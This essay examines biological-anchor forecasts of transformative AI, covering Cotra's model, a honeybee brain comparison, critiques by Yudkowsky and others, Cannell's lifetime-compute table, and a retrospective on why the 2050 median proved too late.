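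A 10,000-fold change in model size shifts the forecast by only fifteen years because the forecast assumes that the computation developers can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, grows several times over every year. A model a tenth the size does a tenth as much computation per second and, with a tenth as many parameters, needs only about a sixth as many examples, so training it takes about a sixtieth of the computation. Four such reductions cut the training computation by a factor of 16 million. At 3.6 times a year, the rate Alexander later gave for this growth, affordable computation increases by that factor in 13 years.

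Shor's result implies that each factor of ten in the model's size is worth just under four years. This rule gives a rough date for the other ratios that came out of the bee study:

| Bee's computation ÷ network's | Transformative model (FLOP/s) | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's estimate, without the bee study | 10¹⁶ | 2050 |
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | 2046 |
| 20 (the network Shor chose, counted correctly) | 5 × 10¹³ | 2041 |
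| 140 (a smaller network that processes five images) | 7 × 10¹² | 2038 |
| 1,000 (Shor's figure) | 10¹² | 2035 |
| 2,300 (the smaller network against a whole bee brain) | 4 × 10¹¹ | 2034 |

Correcting the fiftyfold error in Shor's count for the network therefore changes the forecast by about six years. The row for a ratio of one shows that Cotra's tenfold penalty accounts for only about four years of the forecast.

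Uncertainty about how much computation a synapse does does not affect the result of this calculation. If every synapse does ten times as much as Carlsmith thought, the bee uses ten times as much computation, and the ratio becomes 10,000 instead of 1,000. But the human brain also uses ten times as much, so dividing by the new ratio still gives 10¹² FLOP/s. The errors in the bee and human estimates cancel, which is an advantage of measuring an animal instead of guessing a penalty.

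The difference between a bee and a person doesn't cancel out. The calculation assumes that an artificial network has the same advantage over a bee's brain as over a human brain, which is about 75,000 times larger. Data from one animal can't test that assumption. If the advantage shrank by a factor of three for every tenfold increase in brain size, a 1,000-fold advantage over a bee would become about a fivefold advantage over a human. The advantage could also grow with brain size. To find out, researchers would need the same measurement for a fish, a mouse and a monkey, on several tasks each.

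Even for the bee, the measurement covers only one task. Shor therefore advised moving the median only to about 2045, a third of the way to the calculated date. Rohin Shah also ended up near 2045, after guessing that a transformative model would use a twentieth of the brain's computation. The rule above would give 2041 for a twentieth, but both adjusted their estimates by intuition.

Changing several other inputs together also had a modest effect. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reported that the median moved from 2052 to about 2065 when he changed the weights of the hypotheses, slowed economic growth, cut the share of GDP that anyone would spend, and assumed slower progress in hardware and faster progress in algorithms. The faster progress in algorithms brought the date forward, while the lower budget and slower progress in hardware pushed it back, so the small total change doesn't show that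 each input mattered little.

### Whether brains can predict AI at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about risks from AI since the 1990s, rejected this method of forecasting in December 2021. He began with Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI in 2010. Moravec expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the human brain's computing power by then. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

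Cotra can reply that Moravec left out the computation needed for training, which her report includes. Yudkowsky argued that the mistake is more basic, because brains and AI systems use computation in completely different ways. He compared it to forecasting that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. People can see that this forecast is silly because they know that brains and chips use energy differently. In his view, they miss the same problem with computation only because they don't know how either brains or AI systems turn computation into thought.

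Alexander makes the same point with numbers through his Victorian scientist, who expects ships to reach space once they are as wide as the moon. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was about 200 metres long. The scientist takes the moon to be 350 kilometres across, a tenth of its true width, and assumes that ships double in length every 18 years. Ships would then match the moon after 10.8 doublings, in 2052, the same year as Cotra's median. Alexander admitted that he had fudged the numbers to get that date. His joke shows that a precise trend and a precise target can produce a precise date even when the trend and target are unrelated.

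Computation is a better guide than power use or width because networks that use more of it usually perform better, given enough data. Computation can also substitute for understanding to some extent. Someone with no idea how to design a mind could in principle search through vast numbers of designs, as evolution did, and better ideas reduce the computation that search needs. Cotra accounts for this with an allowance for algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky replied that researchers would use a different method from the one she considered, not a more efficient version of it.

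He tested her allowance for better algorithms against the past. If better algorithms only halve the computation needed every two or three years, then someone with the techniques of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program. That seems wrong, since the programs of 2006 would probably have stayed weak on any computer. The commenter Mark Xu answered that more computation helps each algorithm much only up to a point, and that new algorithms mostly raise that point. On this view, the amount of computation available determines the pace of progress, and researchers soon find an algorithm that can use it.

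In the essay *Brain Efficiency*, the AI forecaster Jacob Cannell takes nearly the opposite position to Yudkowsky. He argues that brains are already highly efficient, and so expects advanced AI to use computation and data in predictable, brain-like ways. He counts the success of deep learning, which borrowed its basic design from the brain, as evidence. Chess is evidence against him, because Stockfish plays at Kasparov's level with a tiny fraction of the computation that Moravec attributed to Kasparov's brain, and doesn't work like a brain. The disagreement may depend on whether deep learning or Stockfish is the better model for general intelligence. Language models are much more like deep learning's successes than like Stockfish, which favours Cannell, but their resemblance to brains doesn't guarantee that they need a similar amount of computation.

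Holden Karnofsky replied that the method is better at putting bounds on the date than at pinpointing it. He also called it, with caveats, the forecast he found most informative. The argument for a bound is that training one enormous network is a brute-force way to build transformative AI. Researchers can use this approach once they can afford it, and transformative AI will come sooner if they find a cleverer one. Epoch AI calls the result a "soft upper bound" on how long transformative AI will take. The bound is soft because a war, a shortage of data or a ban could cause delays.

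Animal comparisons are more useful for setting a bound than for predicting a date. The brute-force route fails if artificial networks are vastly less efficient than brains, because even a network ten times the size of the brain would then be far too small. Evidence that networks perform at least roughly as well as animals with brains of similar size makes this less likely, even if it doesn't show how much better the networks are. The bee study provides limited evidence of this kind.

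Treating the estimate as a bound is also consistent with most of what Yudkowsky said. He thought that knowledge about building AI mostly accumulates, which reduces the computation required, so estimates from biology come out too late. He objected to putting the middle of the forecast at the point where the brute-force method becomes affordable. Cotra put it there because she thought the reasons to expect an earlier date roughly balanced the possible obstacles.

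### Comparing training with a lifetime

In 2022 Cannell suggested comparing an AI's training compute with the computation an animal's brain does while it learns during its life. He multiplied each brain's rate by its learning time. A honeybee comes to 10¹⁷ operations, which matches the central estimate of 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s over about three months. His figures include:

| Animal or program | Operations during learning or training |
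|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ |
| DeepMind's program for Atari games | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

Cannell thought most people would rank these systems by intelligence in much the same order. He expected AI to become as capable as a raven between 2016 and 2024 and as capable as a human between 2026 and 2032, based on the growth of training compute. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2032 at about 75%.

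The original comparison has a weakness: it matches an untrained network to the same animal as a trained one. Cannell's measure depends on training compute, so an untrained network matches no animal. Training compute is also harder to change with a setting than the amount of search in a chess program.

AlphaStar shows the problem with forecasting AI by comparing its training compute to the computation animals use to learn. According to Cotra, AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP to train, which equals the computation that five ravens or a million honeybees use to learn, but it can play only one video game. Cannell accounted for this by saying that training compute sets only an upper limit on what a system can do, and that narrow systems reach a given level in their own field earlier. On that view, a program would be evidence against the measure only if it were much more capable than its matching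 animal, not if it were less capable.

Another difficulty is whether to count evolution as part of an animal's training. Cotra estimated that our ancestors' brains collectively did at least 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP every second, so AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than one second of evolution. By that measure, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first animals with neurons, which biologists believe were tiny creatures like jellyfish. She took AlphaStar's actual skill as a sign that training an AI needs far less computation than evolution used. Cannell mostly leaves evolution out, arguing that the genome is too small to store much of what a brain knows. AlphaStar thus matches a bee, a raven or a jellyfish, depending on whether one counts its computation while playing, an animal's lifetime or the animal's whole ancestry.

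Cotra's lifetime hypothesis resembles Cannell's method, but she gave it a weight of only 5% because AI models need far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which she equated with about 3,000 years of human reading. She also doubted that transformative AI would cost so little that a large company could already have paid for it, since none had. She therefore multiplied the human lifetime figure by about 1,000 before using it.

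As of the end of 2026, Cannell's dates look more accurate than Cotra's, though his period for human-level AI has only just begun. The computation available for training has grown about 3.6-fold a year, according to the 2026 Astral Codex Ten review. Six years of growth at that rate from GPT-3's training computation gives 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 70 human lifetimes of brain computation by Cannell's estimate. AI now does some intellectual work better than nearly anyone, but it still can't take over everything a person does, so one lifetime's worth of computation was evidently not enough by itself to produce human-level AI.

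### What went wrong with 2050

In February 2026 Alexander looked back at Cotra's forecast and judged its median about twenty years too late. The main error was in the growth of effective compute, which is the computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Alexander relied on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who had compared a later version of the model with data from Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten gives these annual growth rates, except for the assumed growth in computation, which follows from the other two:

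| | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation available for training | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. Cotra relied mainly on the study in which the computation needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 over seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because a system that nobody had built yet would be harder to improve. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

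Effective compute would grow a trillionfold in 22 years if it multiplied by 3.6 each year, and in 12 years if it multiplied by 10.7. Crox put the measured rates into the later version of the model, which also accounts for AI speeding up AI research, and the model gave a date of 2030.

Alexander thought Cotra's biological quantities had held up surprisingly well. He found that the extreme hypotheses roughly cancel out, and that a forecast using only the brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date. He couldn't tell whether this was due to good design or luck.

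The comparison with animals had too little influence on the forecast to cause a large error, so this doesn't show that the comparison was sound. Cotra's tenfold penalty multiplies the training compute by about 60, an increase developers gain in less than two years at the measured growth rate. Even Shor's factor of 10,000 in the model's size, which moved the original forecast by 15 years, would move the corrected one by only seven, because the starting estimate matters less when effective compute grows faster.

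The 2030 date doesn't confirm the model size of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s either. A model a hundredth of that size would bring the corrected forecast forward by three to four years, to 2026 or 2027. Cotra defined a transformative effect as making the world economy grow ten times as fast as it used to. That isn't happening, so a much smaller size would soon start to look wrong. But the other inputs are uncertain enough to move the date by several years too, so even if transformative AI arrived in 2030, a forecaster could not work out the right number of FLOP/s from the date.

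### A language model between a bee and a mouse

Current language models allow a more direct test, because people can judge what they do without waiting for a date. The developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for anyone to run. Many of the largest are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose that such a model uses 40 billion parameters per token and writes 50 tokens a second:

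40 billion parameters × 2 FLOP × 50 tokens per second = 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s

That is about as much computation as 300 honeybee brains or slightly more than one mouse brain, and 1/250 of the central estimate for a human brain. It is also below Carlsmith's low estimate for humans, 10¹³ FLOP/s. The count leaves out the arithmetic for comparing each token with earlier ones, which can be substantial when the text is long.

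Fifty tokens a second is much faster than anyone reads, so the figure for that speed is too high for a comparison by Cotra's measure, FLOP per subjective second. At a person's reading speed, about five tokens a second, the model uses 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, about as much as 30 honeybees or an eighth of a mouse. In 2020 Cotra thought it quite unlikely that a transformative model would need only 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP per subjective second, because that would make artificial networks much more efficient than brains.

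AI models can write software, which no mouse can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures them by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten summarised METR's results as showing that models could do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing on tasks that take hours, and were close to doing tasks that take a full day. The strongest models have since passed that point, and AI has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

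The developers of the strongest models don't publish the models' sizes, and open-weight models are somewhat less capable. But even if the strongest models use a hundred times as many parameters per token as the example, they would need only 4 × 10¹³ FLOP per subjective second. That is 1/25 of the central estimate for a human brain and 1/250 of the figure for Cotra's transformative model.

Cotra's figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second was for the algorithms of 2020, so a fair test has to allow for algorithmic progress since then. Threefold progress a year for six years would be a factor of about 730. If all of that progress had gone into making the model smaller, the requirement would now be 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per subjective second. The example model uses 34 times less than that, but a model a hundred times its size would use about three times more than the requirement.

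Under Karnofsky's test, if models seem more capable than animals with brains of similar size, that suggests forecasters have overestimated how large a model they need. Models far exceed such animals in software and mathematics. These abilities matter most for speeding up research, which is one of the ways Cotra thought AI could transform the economy. So for her purpose, the evidence now favours a figure below 10¹⁶.

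The case is weaker for the abilities that mice have. A mouse that explores a new house remembers the way to the food the next day. A language model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so it has to keep notes and reread them, or its developers have to train it further. A mouse also runs, climbs and balances by controlling its body from moment to moment, and this is still hard for robots. Someone who weighted these abilities most heavily could still place a language model near a mouse.

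Computation per second also leaves out how long a task takes. Suppose that the example model reads and writes a million tokens to finish a piece of software that would take a programmer eight hours:

Model: 1 million tokens × 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP = 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

Programmer: 28,800 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The model could make 360 attempts before it used as much computation as the programmer's brain. If it succeeds once in ten tries, and there is a way to identify the successful attempt, it still uses about 1/36 as much. On a task that a person finishes in a second, the model can use more computation than the brain. Recognising a friend's face takes a brain at most 10¹⁵ FLOP, while a model that wrote 20,000 tokens of reasoning about a photograph would use 1.6 × 10¹⁵.

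Counting training changes the result again. A training run of 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses as much computation as nine billion of these software tasks. If people gave the model only a million tasks, training would add 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to each, 24 times what the programmer's brain uses in the eight hours. With a billion tasks, it would add 7 × 10¹⁷, about a fortieth of the programmer's figure. The programmer needed training too, about 10²⁴ FLOP by Cotra's estimate for a human childhood and youth, but nobody can copy what the programmer learned into another person. Developers can train a model once and run any number of copies, so its computation per task keeps falling as more people use it.
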